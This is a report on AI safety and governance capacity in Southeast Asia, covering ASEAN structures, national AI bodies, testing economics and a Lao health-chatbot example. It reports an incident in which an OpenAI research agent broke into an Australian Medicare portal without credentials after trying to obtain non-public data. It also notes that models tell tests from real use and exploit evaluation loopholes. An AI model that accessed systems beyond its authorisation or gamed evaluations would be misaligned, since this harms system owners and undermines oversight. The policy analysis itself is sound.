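# Building AI safety and governance capacity in Southeast Asia and similar regions

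## Southeast Asia, ASEAN and AI safety

Building AI safety and governance capacity means equipping public institutions to identify how AI systems go wrong and respond. Much of the writing on this subject focuses on the few countries whose companies make the leading systems. People and governments in Southeast Asia, by contrast, mostly use AI from abroad, and they deal with it as eleven separate states that share one regional organisation, the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN).

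### The eleven members

Indonesia, Malaysia, the Philippines, Singapore and Thailand founded ASEAN in Bangkok on 8 August 1967. ASEAN's list of entry dates shows that five more states had joined by 1999. Timor-Leste became the eleventh member on 26 October 2025, 14 years after it applied, according to the Government of Timor-Leste's *ASEAN Media Guide* (2025).

| Member | Joined | Form of government | Official or national languages |
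|---|---|---|---|
| Indonesia | 1967 | Presidential republic | Indonesian |
| Malaysia | 1967 | Federal constitutional monarchy | Malay |
| Philippines | 1967 | Presidential republic | Filipino, English |
| Singapore | 1967 | Parliamentary republic | English, Malay, Mandarin, Tamil |
| Thailand | 1967 | Constitutional monarchy | Thai |
| Brunei | 1984 | Absolute monarchy | Malay |
| Vietnam | 1995 | One-party socialist republic | Vietnamese |
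| Laos | 1997 | One-party socialist republic | Lao |
| Myanmar | 1997 | Republic, army-dominated since a coup in 2021 | Burmese |
| Cambodia | 1999 | Constitutional monarchy with one dominant party | Khmer |
| Timor-Leste | 2025 | Semi-presidential republic | Tetum, Portuguese |

The ASEAN member states together have roughly 684 million people, a total calculated from ASEAN (2026), which reports that 160.8 million people are aged 15 to 29 and make up 23.5% of the population. Vietnam has about 99 million inhabitants and Timor-Leste 1.2 million, according to Wikipedia's table *Member states of ASEAN*, while Brunei has fewer than half a million. Indonesia has more people than Vietnam and by far the biggest economy in the region, as The Globalist's *Southeast Asia as a powerhouse* notes.

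Incomes differ about as much. Brunei's output per head is around $35,410, second in ASEAN behind Singapore, according to International Monetary Fund figures reproduced by MEXC, a cryptocurrency exchange. Saigoneer's *ASEAN Welcomes East Timor, Asia's Youngest Nation, as 11th Member* reported that Timor-Leste's economy is worth about $2 billion, the smallest in ASEAN. That works out at about $1,600 a person, and a similar calculation gives about $2,800 for Cambodia. These figures come from secondary sources and different years, so the exact ratios are unreliable, but no plausible correction would close the gap of twenty to one between Brunei and Timor-Leste.

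The leaders who signed ASEAN's founding Charter in 2007 reflect its political range: one sultan, two presidents and seven prime ministers, two of whom were generals (one retired). English is the association's only working language, so officials negotiate in English about chatbots that most of their citizens will use in Thai, Burmese, Khmer or Vietnamese.

### How ASEAN decides

Under Article 20 of the *2007 Charter of the Association of Southeast Asian Nations*, the treaty that gave ASEAN its legal personality, members decide by consultation and consensus. A proposal passes without a vote when no government objects strongly enough to stop it. If members cannot agree, the question goes to the ASEAN Summit, the twice-yearly meeting of heads of state or government. The leaders may choose another way to settle it, but the Charter provides no default voting rule.

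ASEAN's consensus rule is looser for economic commitments. Members may carry these out under a formula known as "ASEAN Minus X", which lets the states that are ready go first and the rest follow later, but all members must first agree to use it. It is unclear whether an agreement on AI safety would count as an economic commitment, although ASEAN keeps most of its AI work in its economic branch.

Members also promise not to interfere in one another's internal affairs. ASEAN therefore has no inspectors who could demand test results from an AI company in Hanoi, and no office that could overrule a regulator in Bangkok. The Charter requires each state to pass the domestic laws needed to meet its commitments, but a serious breach goes to the Summit, where the government at fault has an equal seat.

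The ASEAN chair rotates every year in the alphabetical order of the members' English names. Members can change the order, as they did when the Philippines followed Malaysia in 2026 in place of Myanmar. On 17 November 2026, President Ferdinand Marcos Jr. handed the chair to Singapore for 2027, according to Xinhua's *49th ASEAN Summit concludes in Philippines* (2026). The chair hosts the summits, presides over the main councils and speaks for ASEAN abroad. It has no extra vote and cannot compel anyone, but it can put its own concerns on the agenda for the year. In 2026 the Philippines promoted a leaders' declaration on AI for small businesses, a topic not closely related to AI safety. Singapore has chosen "deeper integration, wider partnerships" as its theme.

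The Secretariat, in Jakarta, provides what continuity there is. Under the Charter, the Secretary-General helps members carry out agreements, monitors their progress and reports on it to the Summit once a year. If a member falls behind, the Secretariat can report this but cannot impose fines or issue orders. The European Commission, by contrast, proposes laws and can take member states to court. Members contribute equally to the Secretariat's operating budget each year, whatever the size of their economies.

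### The bodies that handle AI

ASEAN divides its work into three "communities": political-security, economic and socio-cultural. The annex to the ASEAN Charter, last updated in December 2025, lists the body responsible for digital policy, the ASEAN Digital Ministers' Meeting (ADGMIN), under the economic community (ASEAN, 2007). In 2007, the annex listed a meeting of telecommunications and information technology ministers in its place. A council of telecommunications regulators still works under ADGMIN.

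The ASEAN Digital Senior Officials' Meeting (ADGSOM) sits below the ministers and is made up of civil servants from their ministries. ASEAN's *Joint Media Statement* (2026), which the digital ministers adopted in Hanoi in January, identifies ADGSOM as the lead body for coordinating and advising on AI across the association. A Working Group on AI Governance supports ADGSOM and is the contact point for companies and for Dialogue Partners, the outside states and blocs, such as Japan or China, that have formal standing relations with ASEAN. The working group builds on two ASEAN guides on AI governance and ethics from 2024 and 2025. According to CADE's *ASEAN launches AI Safety Network to coordinate regional standards and risk management*, a newer voluntary body, the ASEAN AI Safety Network (ASEAN AI SAFE), is meant to support both ADGSOM and the working group.

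The ASEAN digital ministers' meeting rotates its chair separately from ASEAN itself. Vietnam chaired the January 2026 meeting while the Philippines chaired ASEAN, and the next meeting will take place in Brunei in January 2027, when Singapore chairs ASEAN. A government that wants ASEAN to act on AI may therefore have to persuade two chairs with different priorities.

Most of what these ASEAN bodies produce is advice. In Hanoi, the ministers took note of recommendations from a dialogue with industry on AI, which were designed as "adaptable guidance rather than prescriptive frameworks" so that each state could choose what suited it. The main exception so far is the ASEAN Digital Economy Framework Agreement (DEFA), a legally binding pact that includes cooperation on AI. Ministers signed it on 14 November 2026, and ASEAN expects it to enter into force in early 2027, according to Xinhua's *49th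 ASEAN Summit kicks off in Philippines* (2026).

### Safety and governance

AI safety is the work of preventing serious harm from AI systems, including the testing this requires. Harm may come from malfunction, when a system gets something badly wrong; from misuse, as when a criminal gang uses a chatbot to write scam messages; or from loss of control, when a system acts outside the authority its operators gave it and they cannot readily stop it. AI governance is broader, covering the laws, standards, institutions and voluntary rules that determine how people build and use AI.

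Suppose a mother in rural Cambodia asks a chatbot, in Khmer, how much paracetamol to give a feverish two-year-old, and it replies with an adult dose. This is a safety failure, and it raises technical questions about how often such errors happen, whether the same model gives the right dose in English, and whether the fault lies in the translation, a shortage of Khmer training data, or a safety filter that its developers tuned on English text. Someone with fluent Khmer, some medical knowledge and access to the model could find out by asking it a few hundred such questions and checking the answers.

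Suppose the child falls ill. Who is liable: the American company that trained the model, the Phnom Penh start-up that built an app on it, or the clinic that recommended the app? Can the health ministry order the app off the market, and can it make the developer hand over its test results? These are governance questions, and no amount of testing answers them. (At ASEAN level they would also cross a boundary, because the health ministers meet under the socio-cultural community and the digital ministers under the economic one.)

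In practice the two kinds of work depend on each other. A liability rule gives companies a reason to test in Khmer, and without test results a court or ministry has little evidence to use when it applies the rule. That may be why officials often group the terms together. Kao Kim Hourn, ASEAN's Secretary-General, referred to "AI safety, ethics, and governance principles" when he described ASEAN AI SAFE to a meeting in Shanghai in July (Kao 2026, *Remarks at the High-Level Meeting on Global AI Governance*). The distinction still matters for hiring, because testing a model takes engineers and drafting a statute takes lawyers, and a government may have plenty of one and hardly any of the other.

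### Frontier systems and where they come from

"Frontier" systems are the most capable general-purpose models of their day. Companies now deploy them as agents that write and run code, operate other software and complete long tasks with little supervision, so an agent may act on a mistake before anyone reads its output. Most of the companies that build frontier systems are in the United States, and most of their serious competitors are in China. HeadTopics' *ASEAN adopts online scam principles, DEFA signed as Marcos hands chairship* reports that President Donald Trump told ASEAN leaders in Manila in November 2026 that the United States was "leading everybody by a lot" in what he called super intelligence. He was promoting his country's industry, so his claim is weak evidence of the size of the lead. None of ASEAN's eleven members is home to a developer of frontier systems.

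### AI safety institutes and their network

An AI safety institute is a public or publicly backed body that evaluates advanced AI systems and advises its government on them. An evaluation is a structured test of what a system can do, or of how often it behaves harmfully. The institutes also publish their findings, but they are usually not regulators and leave any bans to other bodies.

The name no longer reliably identifies an AI safety institute, because several have dropped the word "safety" or never had it. Britain's is now the AI Security Institute (AISI). The American one is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), and France has a National Institute for AI Evaluation and Security. Canada and Singapore still use "safety" in their institutes' names.

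Ten members set up the International Network of AI Safety Institutes in November 2024. At a meeting in San Diego in December 2025, they renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, and Britain became its coordinator, as the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* announced. The membership did not change. AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (July 2026) lists the members as Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States.

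The network's members mainly work together on how to test AI models. Two institutes can ask the same model identical medical questions and report different scores because one gave the model more computing time for each answer or marked it more leniently. The network's first joint guidance, completed around a meeting in Seoul in July 2026, addresses such problems. It covers how to define a test's purpose and choose benchmarks to fit, how to keep settings and scoring comparable, how to draw out a model's full ability (called elicitation), and what to log during testing. Its intended readers include independent evaluators outside government. The network plans to work on testing agents next.

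Singapore's institute contributed a paper on how to test a whole AI system rather than the model inside it, a problem close to the Khmer example. The model is the trained component, while the system is everything the user interacts with, including the instructions, databases and filters that a local company has added. A developer in California may have tested its model carefully and still know nothing about the app in Phnom Penh that uses it.

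The network is a forum for experts and has no authority over companies or its own members. Governments also bring their own interests to it, and NIST (2026) said that CAISI would use the discussions to advocate for American interests as well as for sound measurement. Still, ten of the better-equipped governments and blocs compare their methods there, and Singapore is the only one of ASEAN's eleven members that takes part. ASEAN is not a member as a bloc, although the European Union and France both are.

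## Why a region that imports its AI might want safety capacity

No Southeast Asian government decides how American or Chinese companies train their models, so it isn't obvious that any of them should pay to test one. The argument that they should has four premises:

1. People in the region use, or are exposed to, AI systems that foreign companies build.
2. Those companies' tests cover the region's languages, laws and typical harms poorly.
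3. Nobody outside the region has a strong reason to fill the gap.
4. States save money by sharing the work.

If all four premises are true, the region should build safety capacity (staff, legal powers, tools, data, access and money), much of it jointly. Each premise is open to dispute, and even together they aren't conclusive, because a government may have better uses for the money.

### Exposure to foreign systems

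Safety capacity may matter even if few people in the region use AI. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) puts adoption at probably below 10% across much of Asia, but even 5% of ASEAN's population would be about 34 million people. An AI system can also harm a country where nobody has chosen to use it, as happened in Australia in 2026.

That June, OpenAI, the American company that makes ChatGPT, had an internal agent researching medical spending. The agent lacked the usual safeguards of the company's public models. It first tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, according to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), a timeline based on emails and texts that a minister tabled in parliament. Before dawn on 19 June, Australian time, it broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, the public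 health insurance scheme. OpenAI later said the model had found a way to make the server run its commands without an account or password. The agent read parts of internal program files and settings, listed other files and created a small test file. The company found no evidence that it had reached patient records.

OpenAI's security staff had documented the incident by 12 August, after a review of billions of past agent runs. On 10 September, 83 days after the break-in, they emailed a public tip-off address at Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare. Agency staff noticed the email the next afternoon and confirmed the vulnerability on 15 September. The Prime Minister's office and Australia's own AI Safety Institute heard about it nine days after the email arrived.

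Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* reported that Richard Marles, the deputy prime minister, called the impact "relatively minor", and that the portal was an old system researchers used for aggregate data. Marles also described the agent's contact with three other official sites as "entirely normal", but according to the later timeline, the agent tried to get non-public data from one of them, the health institute's site.

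Australia could probably have found out only part of this without OpenAI. Services Australia might have found the hole through a penetration test (a deliberate attempt to break into one's own system), since the hole was reachable from the public internet. Server logs could in principle have shown the strange commands and the new file, but probably not that the intruder was an AI agent or that its task was only to look up spending figures. The AI Safety Institute could not have tested the model beforehand without OpenAI's cooperation, because the company had not released it.

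The Medicare case is therefore hard to use as an argument for more testing. Australia has a safety institute and belongs to the international network of them, yet it still depended on an email. Better cybersecurity and a duty to report would have helped more than another team of evaluators. Capacity did matter afterwards, when a round-the-clock operations centre and a team of penetration testers could check OpenAI's claim within days. Many ASEAN states would struggle to do the same. In an interview republished by the trade association BIIA, Jam Kraprayoon, a researcher at the American think tank IAPS, said he expects the region to be more exposed to AI-related cyber risks because many of its countries have weaker basic cybersecurity.

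Fraud poses a different kind of risk to Southeast Asia because many of the people misusing AI for it are in the region. Criminal groups defraud people online from compounds known as scam centres, many of them in Myanmar, Cambodia and Laos, often using trafficked workers. With a language model, a scammer can write a convincing message in a language they don't speak. Bengio and colleagues found ample documentation of criminals using AI for scams and fraud, but little systematic data on how common or severe the harm is. It is therefore hard to say how much AI has worsened the region's scam industry, which was large before chatbots existed.

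A regional testing team could check whether a model that refuses to draft a romance scam in English will draft one in Vietnamese, and report the result to the developer. The team could do little about a gang that runs an open-weight model (one that anybody can download and modify) on its own computers. Police and banks would still have to do most of the work of stopping scam centres.

### Gaps in developers' tests

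Southeast Asia has more than 1,000 spoken languages, and AI training data contain little of many of them, according to Roupakia, Zhang and colleagues (2025) in *AI risks and governance in Southeast Asia*. This evidence about training supports the second premise only indirectly, because a company could train a model on very little Lao and still test it thoroughly in Lao. But it seems unlikely that many do, and researchers have measured safety gaps between languages.

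The gap may also close by itself. Developers have a commercial reason to make their products work in Indonesian, and each generation of models tends to handle smaller languages better. If the region takes three years to agree on a test suite, the problems it was meant to catch may be gone by the time it is ready.

That is a good reason to build tests quickly and revise them often. It is a less persuasive argument when the problem involves laws or local harms, because better translation doesn't fix those problems. A joke about a king that is harmless in California can send a user in Thailand to prison, and a model with perfect Thai may still write it. Someone has to decide whether the model should warn the user, refuse, or answer as it would anywhere else, and a developer has no particular authority to make that choice.

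However, local testers would face one of the same problems as developers. Bengio and colleagues reported that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations, so a good score may overstate how safely a model behaves. Translating a weak test into Burmese would not fix this. A regional team would add more by studying real use, such as how a clinic's chatbot answers the questions patients send.

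### Who else might fill the gap

The third premise is too strong. Developers want customers in Jakarta and dislike scandals, and foreign governments have reasons to help (Australia, for example, has made ASEAN an offer). OpenAI reported the Medicare incident although no law required it to. By 29 September it had apologised and announced an Australian task force to prevent future attacks, according to The Queenslander's *OpenAI apologises for Medicare hack, creates task force* (2026).

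Outsiders mainly lack a rule obliging developers to report such incidents. At hearings in October, OpenAI and Anthropic, a rival American developer, acknowledged to Australia's parliament that companies currently decide for themselves whether to report them, according to the Saudi newspaper Okaz's *أستراليا تفرض رقابة مشددة على شركات الذكاء الاصطناعي بعد اختراق حكومي*. Both said they would welcome a law that required it. HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties* reported that the agent had broken no existing Australian law and that the federal police did not investigate because nobody had formally reported a crime.

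Australia is now trying to create such an obligation. On 10 November its government accepted all 18 recommendations of a rapid review, and it plans a regulator that could evaluate models independently and penalise companies. The review recommends only that the government "consider" mandatory, time-bound reporting, as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026). Some headlines overstated this, including The Express Tribune's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach* (2026). EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026) reports that the published review created no new duty and set no start date. The government intends to put legislation to parliament in 2027.

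It therefore seems that outsiders may help, but on their own schedule and with their own priorities. OpenAI emailed a public inbox about the incident 29 days after recording it internally. A government that wants to hear sooner needs a law requiring earlier notice, and people who can tell whether a company's account is complete.

### What pooling saves

Suppose a test system costs *F* to build and *L* to adapt to each country. *F* covers the software that sends questions to a model and records the answers. In Cambodia, for example, *L* would cover Khmer speakers and Cambodian doctors to write the questions and mark the answers. Eleven states that each build their own system pay 11(*F* + *L*) in total. Sharing one system reduces the total to *F* + 11*L*, a saving of 10*F*, so pooling is worthwhile if coordination (meetings, translation, a secretariat, delay) costs less than 10*F*.

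The numbers below are invented to show how the saving behaves. They are in millions of dollars.

| Illustration | *F* | *L* | Cost if states act alone | Cost of pooling | Saving before coordination costs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expensive system, cheap adaptation | 5 | 0.5 | 60.5 | 10.5 | 50 |
| Cheap system, expensive adaptation | 0.5 | 5 | 60.5 | 55.5 | 5 |
| As in the first row, but only three states would have built their own | 5 | 0.5 | 16.5 | 10.5 | 6 |

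The second row matters because the regional case rests on local languages and laws, and states cannot share those costs, so pooling saves less when the problem is more local. The third row is probably nearer to the truth than the first, since Timor-Leste would not have built a $5 million test system alone. In that row the cash saving shrinks to $6 million, but eight more countries get a system they would otherwise lack. Whether that is a success depends on whether the aim is to save money or to widen coverage.

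Even a worthwhile pool may never form, because of what economists call the free-rider problem. If the costs are those in the first row and the finished system is worth $2 million to each of the eleven states after it has paid for its own adaptation, the total value is $22 million. The system costs $5 million to build, so the states should build it. If they split the cost equally, each pays about $455,000 and comes out roughly $1.5 million ahead. But a state that refuses to pay while the other ten go ahead gets the full $2 million, and a state that pays for the whole system because the others refuse loses $3 million. Unless its own share decides whether the project happens, each government does better by holding back, and if enough of them reason this way, nobody builds the system.

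One way out is to restrict the system to states that pay. This works badly for safety, because an untested medical chatbot in Laos can reach users across the border in Thailand. Another is for a rich member to pay for most of the system. Singapore has already built AI Verify, a toolkit for testing AI models and checking how organisations manage them. In a 2023 commentary for RSIS, a Singaporean school of international studies, Karryl Kim Sagun Trajano suggested it as a possible starting point for regional cooperation. If other members can adapt AI Verify, they avoid paying much of *F*, but they still have to pay *L* and the tool they get is one that somebody else designed.

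### Would a common voice carry further?

Acting together might also bring influence. In the BIIA interview, Kraprayoon argued that concerns about AI carry less weight when one country raises them, and that ASEAN would be more likely to influence AI governance if it bargained collectively, using its "large shared market". This is plausible, but he gave no example of it working. He also left out that a large market gives leverage only if the seller believes the buyers might restrict access to it. ASEAN cannot itself block a chatbot across its eleven members, so each government would have to do so separately. A joint position that needs everyone's consent may also end up close to what the least demanding government will accept.

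The Medicare case is a rough test of the claim, because Australia acted alone. It has far fewer people than Indonesia or Vietnam, yet within weeks it had an apology and a task force, and two leading developers had told its parliament that they would accept a reporting law. A country can evidently get a response without being part of a common voice. Still, Australia is rich and had a specific grievance, and what it won was easy for OpenAI to give, so a country like Laos might have got much less.

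So the claim looks strongest for ASEAN's smaller members, and for modest requests where members' interests align. All eleven members could ask developers to report incidents within a fixed number of days to one regional contact point, which would alert the right agency in each country. This would cost little and address a problem that occurred in Canberra, where the warning sat unread for a day and a half.

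### Other uses for the money

Some of the money might do more good in national institutions. A ministry can't use a shared test if it has no staff to interpret the results and no law that lets it act on them, and ASEAN members differ widely in both. Roupakia and colleagues recommended turning ASEAN's voluntary guidance into national law with enforceable safeguards, and strengthening or creating independent oversight bodies. They also recommended shared auditing tools and cross-border model evaluation, so they evidently saw no need to choose between national and regional work. The case for putting national capacity first is convincing for enforcement, which ASEAN cannot do, but weaker for test software, since Laos can pass a law without writing its own software.

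Others would skip regional bodies and work through global ones, because they think nothing smaller can influence a frontier developer. Australia is also considering a global approach. The *Terms of Reference* for the rapid review, set by the Prime Minister's department (PM&C), linked the review to "a global approach to common standards for safety incident reporting". Common standards would spare companies from dealing with dozens of national forms, and could cover training decisions that a regional body would never see. But a global agreement needs the United States and China, and Trajano expected their rivalry to slow one down. She advised ASEAN to join a UN body on AI once one existed and to cooperate regionally in the meantime. That seems sensible, provided that regional rules don't make a later global standard harder to adopt.

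Spending the money on AI adoption and skills instead is the most uncomfortable alternative for supporters of safety capacity. Roupakia and colleagues cited a projection that AI could add up to $950 billion to the region's output by 2030. Such forecasts deserve suspicion, but if even a hundredth of that gain is real, a poor country could lose more by adopting AI slowly than by adopting it carelessly. Public caution may also slow adoption. In a 2021 survey, 33% of Southeast Asians thought that AI would mostly help people in their country over the next 20 years, compared with 39% of people worldwide. People were more optimistic in countries with stronger AI governance, which might suggest that safety work helps adoption. However, the survey predates ChatGPT, and richer countries tend to have both better institutions and other reasons for optimism.

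For the smallest states, the main constraint is probably a shortage of skilled people. Safety testing and procurement draw on some of the same skills, since someone who can check a Khmer chatbot's advice on medicines can also tell the Cambodian health ministry which chatbot to buy. But a ministry with four capable engineers loses a quarter of them whenever it sends one to a regional meeting on testing, even if another government pays for the flight.

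## What capacity consists of and who has it

Safety capacity has eight parts: legal authority, evaluation staff, computing power, access to models, local-language data, incident reporting, steady funding, and independent researchers and civil society groups.

### The eight parts

Legal authority is the power to demand information, set conditions and stop a product. *The Balancing Act*, Woo and Yeoh's survey of all eleven ASEAN members, reports that Vietnam's AI law, the region's first binding one, took effect in March 2026. Singapore is well ahead on most other parts of capacity but shows no sign of wanting a binding AI law. Even without an AI law, a ministry has some authority because it can set conditions on what it buys.

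Evaluation staff design tests, run them and judge the results. They need programming, statistics and knowledge of the subject. Woo and Yeoh, who work at a Malaysian centre for technology policy, wrote that the region has limited skills in red teaming (deliberately trying to make a system misbehave), benchmarking and threat modelling compared with Britain, Japan, South Korea and the United States. Even in Singapore, technical testing services "remain in short supply", according to a public foundation quoted in The Straits Times' *New Singapore scheme to certify firms that test and jailbreak AI systems* (2026).

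Computing power matters less for testing AI than for building it. A tester who questions a model over the internet uses the developer's computers and pays for each answer. A government needs its own machines mainly if it wants to train models, or to run open-weight ones on data that can't leave the country. Budgets don't always reflect this. Malaysia's 2026 budget put RM2 billion into a state-controlled "sovereign AI cloud" and RM18.1 million into the National AI Office, according to The Star's *Malaysia's AI journey* (2025), so the cloud got about 110 times as much. The Rakyat Post's *Budget 2027* (2026) reported that the prime minister was still presenting the cloud as a plan a year later.

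Access to models comes in degrees. Anybody can question a public chatbot. A tester learns more from a fixed version that the developer can't change during testing, and more still from a model that the developer has not yet released. Some models have no public version. In April 2026, Anthropic limited Claude Mythos Preview, which could find and exploit software vulnerabilities on its own, to a chosen group of firms. That June, Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) agreed with Microsoft to explore ways of getting access to frontier models for testing, according to The Straits Times' *Singapore, Microsoft to explore ways to test the safety of frontier AI*. In October, Anthropic promised the Singapore government technical exchanges on evaluating its models, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic to work with Singapore to evaluate AI models*. Both deals are memoranda of understanding,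 which seldom give either side enforceable rights.

Local-language data include the text that developers train on and the questions that testers ask. Under Malaysia's 2027 budget, ministries and schools are to give checked and labelled text to the national language agency, mainly so that the country can build its own AI. Producing test data is a separate job. The questions should resemble what real users ask, experts have to agree on the right answers, and the set should stay off the public internet so that it doesn't end up in a developer's training data.

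Incident reporting requires a channel and someone who reads the reports, and preferably a duty to report. The email about the Medicare break-in had a channel but neither of the other two. Malaysia plans a reporting mechanism in its AI governance bill and would coordinate it with the health ministry on mental health, according to Xinhua's *Malaysia considering measures, response mechanism for high-risk AI, says official* (2026).

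Testing needs steady funding because it has to be repeated when the developer changes the model. Independent researchers and civil society groups matter because a ministry has little reason to publicise the faults of a chatbot it has just bought.

People often confuse safety capacity with AI readiness, which usually means how well prepared a country is to use AI, including its internet connections, skills, data and strategy. AI literacy is narrower and means that ordinary people understand the tools and their limits. Most regional training aims at literacy. Malaysia, for example, has offered three months of free premium AI tools to 100,000 young people who finish an introductory course, according to GovInsider's *Malaysia sets up permanent corporation and safety institute*. This may be a good use of money, but a country could train a million people this way and still have nobody who could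 determine how often a medical chatbot gets a dose wrong. Kraprayoon similarly said in the interview that BIIA republished that officials need to know when to trust an AI system and when to challenge it, as well as how to use a chatbot.

### A health chatbot in Lao

Suppose the health ministry in Vientiane has to decide whether district clinics should use a foreign company's chatbot to answer patients' questions in Lao. In July 2026 Laos had completed a UNESCO readiness assessment and was still drafting its national AI strategy. Little else is public about its capacity to test AI, so some of the failures below are guesses based on what is scarce elsewhere in the region.

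1. The ministry sets its conditions, which takes legal authority. It can write into the contract that the company must allow testing, announce updates, hand over error records and accept suspension. It needs no AI law for this, but it does need bargaining power, and Laos is a small customer. The contract also won't cover the same chatbot on a patient's own phone.

2. Doctors and evaluators decide what counts as a dangerous answer. Telling a patient who may have dengue to take ibuprofen is one, because it can make bleeding worse. The ministry has doctors who know this. It probably has nobody who has turned such knowledge into a marking scheme before.

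3. The ministry gets a fixed version of the system to test, with the instructions and filters that the clinics will use. This takes access. Singapore has memoranda with developers, whereas a ministry in Vientiane would probably have to accept what the sales team offers, and the company could replace the model a week after the test.

4. Somebody writes the questions, say 500 of them, using local-language data from clinic records and nurses. Translating an English test would miss the way patients in Laos describe their symptoms, and many of them speak Hmong, Khmu or another language at home. Regional tools may not help much. Singapore's open model for Southeast Asian languages, SEA-LION, got an update in October 2025 that improved languages "including" seven, according to The Nation's *Singapore to put more than US$779 million into public AI research* (2026), and Lao is not among those named.

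5. The team runs the test and marks the answers. Asking each question five times gives 2,500 answers. The computing bill would probably be a few hundred dollars at most. If two clinicians each spend two minutes on every answer, however, the marking takes about 167 hours, or a month of one doctor's working time.

6. An evaluator explains the result to the minister. Suppose the chatbot gave no dangerous answer to any of the 500 questions. The true rate of dangerous answers could still be as high as about 0.6%, by the usual rule that the upper 95% limit after *n* clean trials is roughly 3/*n*. (The five repeats don't turn this into 2,500 trials, because answers to the same question resemble each other.) If the clinics hold 100,000 chatbot consultations a year, a perfect score is compatible with 600 dangerous answers. Whether that is acceptable depends on what patients would otherwise have, which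 may be a nurse or nothing. Someone who did not choose the product should check the reasoning, and this is where outside researchers are useful.

7. After the launch, a nurse notices a wrong dose. She needs a number to call, and the person who answers needs the power to switch the chatbot off. Incident reporting is weak even in much better-equipped countries.

8. The company updates its model, and the ministry repeats the test. This takes steady funding, and a one-off grant would pay only for the first round.

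The ministry mostly lacks two or three people who have designed a test before, and some assurance that those people will still have jobs in two years. Chips and an AI statute get much of the attention but matter little here. An adviser from Singapore could design the test, but the questions have to come from Lao clinicians.

As a simpler plan, the ministry could try the chatbot in five clinics, with a doctor reading every answer before the patient sees it. At 20 conversations a day in each clinic, it would have 500 real cases within a week. This may well be the better plan for a poor country, but it still needs most of the same parts, including the contract, the marking scheme and someone to do the statistics.

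### The national bodies

The table combines Woo and Yeoh's July 2026 survey with later news about Malaysia and Thailand. A dash means that the survey mentions no dedicated AI body, though digital ministries and cybersecurity teams may still handle AI alongside their other duties.

| State | National AI policy | Dedicated body | Its role |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore | Strategy and voluntary framework | AI Safety Institute | Tests models and systems, studies effects on society |
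| Malaysia | Action plan for 2026–2030, voluntary guidelines, bill in preparation | AI Malaysia, with a safety institute under development | Coordinates policy; the institute is to test systems and advise regulators |
| Thailand | Strategy and voluntary guidelines | AI Governance Practice Center | Trains organisations, tests risks, writes playbooks |
| Indonesia | Strategy, ministry circulars, guidelines for banks | – | The digital ministry and the financial regulator issue guidance |
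| Vietnam | Strategy and binding law | – | – |
| Philippines | Strategy, law proposed | – | – |
| Brunei | Guide on governance and ethics (2025), no strategy | – | – |
| Cambodia | Strategy in draft | – | – |
| Laos | Strategy in draft | – | – |
| Myanmar | No specific strategy | – | – |
| Timor-Leste | No specific strategy | – | – |

The Digital Trust Centre, a national research centre at Nanyang Technological University, does the Singapore AI Safety Institute's technical work, while IMDA sets policy and deals with foreign governments, according to the institute's *About Us*. The technical work focuses on testing across languages and testing agents, and the institute has run joint tests with its Japanese, Canadian and South Korean counterparts. The centre has had a S$50 million grant since October 2022 and aims to develop 100 researchers in "digital trust". Neither number measures the AI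 safety team, because the centre also works on other trust technologies, such as tools for sharing data, and the grant predates the world's first AI safety institutes.

Singapore's testers are not especially independent, either. IMDA is responsible for growing the digital economy as well as for AI safety, and Singapore's sovereign wealth fund, GIC, is a major investor in Anthropic, whose models the government now hopes to evaluate. This gives neighbours who rely on Singapore's results a reason to want outside checks, though it doesn't mean that anybody has softened a finding.

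Malaysia's prime minister launched the National AI Office on 12 December 2024 (MyDIGITAL, *MALAYSIA LAUNCHES NATIONAL AI OFFICE (NAIO)*, 2024). On 28 July 2026 the government replaced it with AI Malaysia Berhad, a permanent corporation under the digital ministry. AI Malaysia's *FAQ* lists the Malaysia AI Safety Institute (MY-AISafe) as one of the corporation's six functions, alongside strategy, implementation, governance, international affairs and skills.

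It is less clear whether the safety institute is working yet. Lowyat.NET's *Govt Launches AI Malaysia Berhad To Lead National AI Strategy, Replacing NAIO* reported its establishment at the July launch, with a long list of tasks, including safety assessments, red teaming, training and support for standards. In October, according to the Egyptian news site El Balad, the digital minister, Gobind Singh Deo, told parliament that the government had set up the institute. On 24 November he told parliament that the government was still "developing" it. Most likely, the institute has been formally set up but has yet to start most of its work. Neither the launch coverage nor the minister's November statement gave a headcount or separate budget for it.

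The parent body's funding has been unsteady. The government gave the National AI Office RM10 million in the 2025 budget and RM18.1 million for 2026. For 2027, AI Malaysia is due to get nearly RM15 million (under US$5 million). If the figures are comparable, that is a cut of about 17% just after the office became a permanent corporation and took on a safety institute. They may not be, because the 2027 budget ties the money to a "safe and ethical AI ecosystem" and a target of 200,000 AI-skilled workers, and AI Malaysia could have other income. Gobind said in August that AI Malaysia needed significant funding to mobilise expertise, according to Bernama's *Digital Ministry Studying Incentives To Promote AI Use In 2027 Budget* (2026). Nearly RM15 million seems too little to pay for a national coordinating agency, a training drive and a serious testing laboratory at once.

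Thailand's AI Governance Practice Center grew out of a smaller body at the Electronic Transactions Development Agency. Woo and Yeoh call this body the AI Governance Clinic and describe it as a place for sharing knowledge and putting the country's voluntary guidelines into practice. Organisations come to it with a problem and get advice. BIIA's interview also lists risk testing as part of the new centre's work. If the centre can test systems as well as advise their owners, it may be the closest thing to a second functioning safety institute in ASEAN, but a single mention of testing is weak evidence that it can.

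In the other eight states, a policy is easier to find than a team. A strategy costs much less than a laboratory, and outside organisations such as UNESCO help governments write one. Vietnam is the most unusual case because its government has more legal authority over AI than any other in the region. It will soon need people who can apply the law, and their number and skill will matter more than anything in the law's text.

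### How people measure capacity

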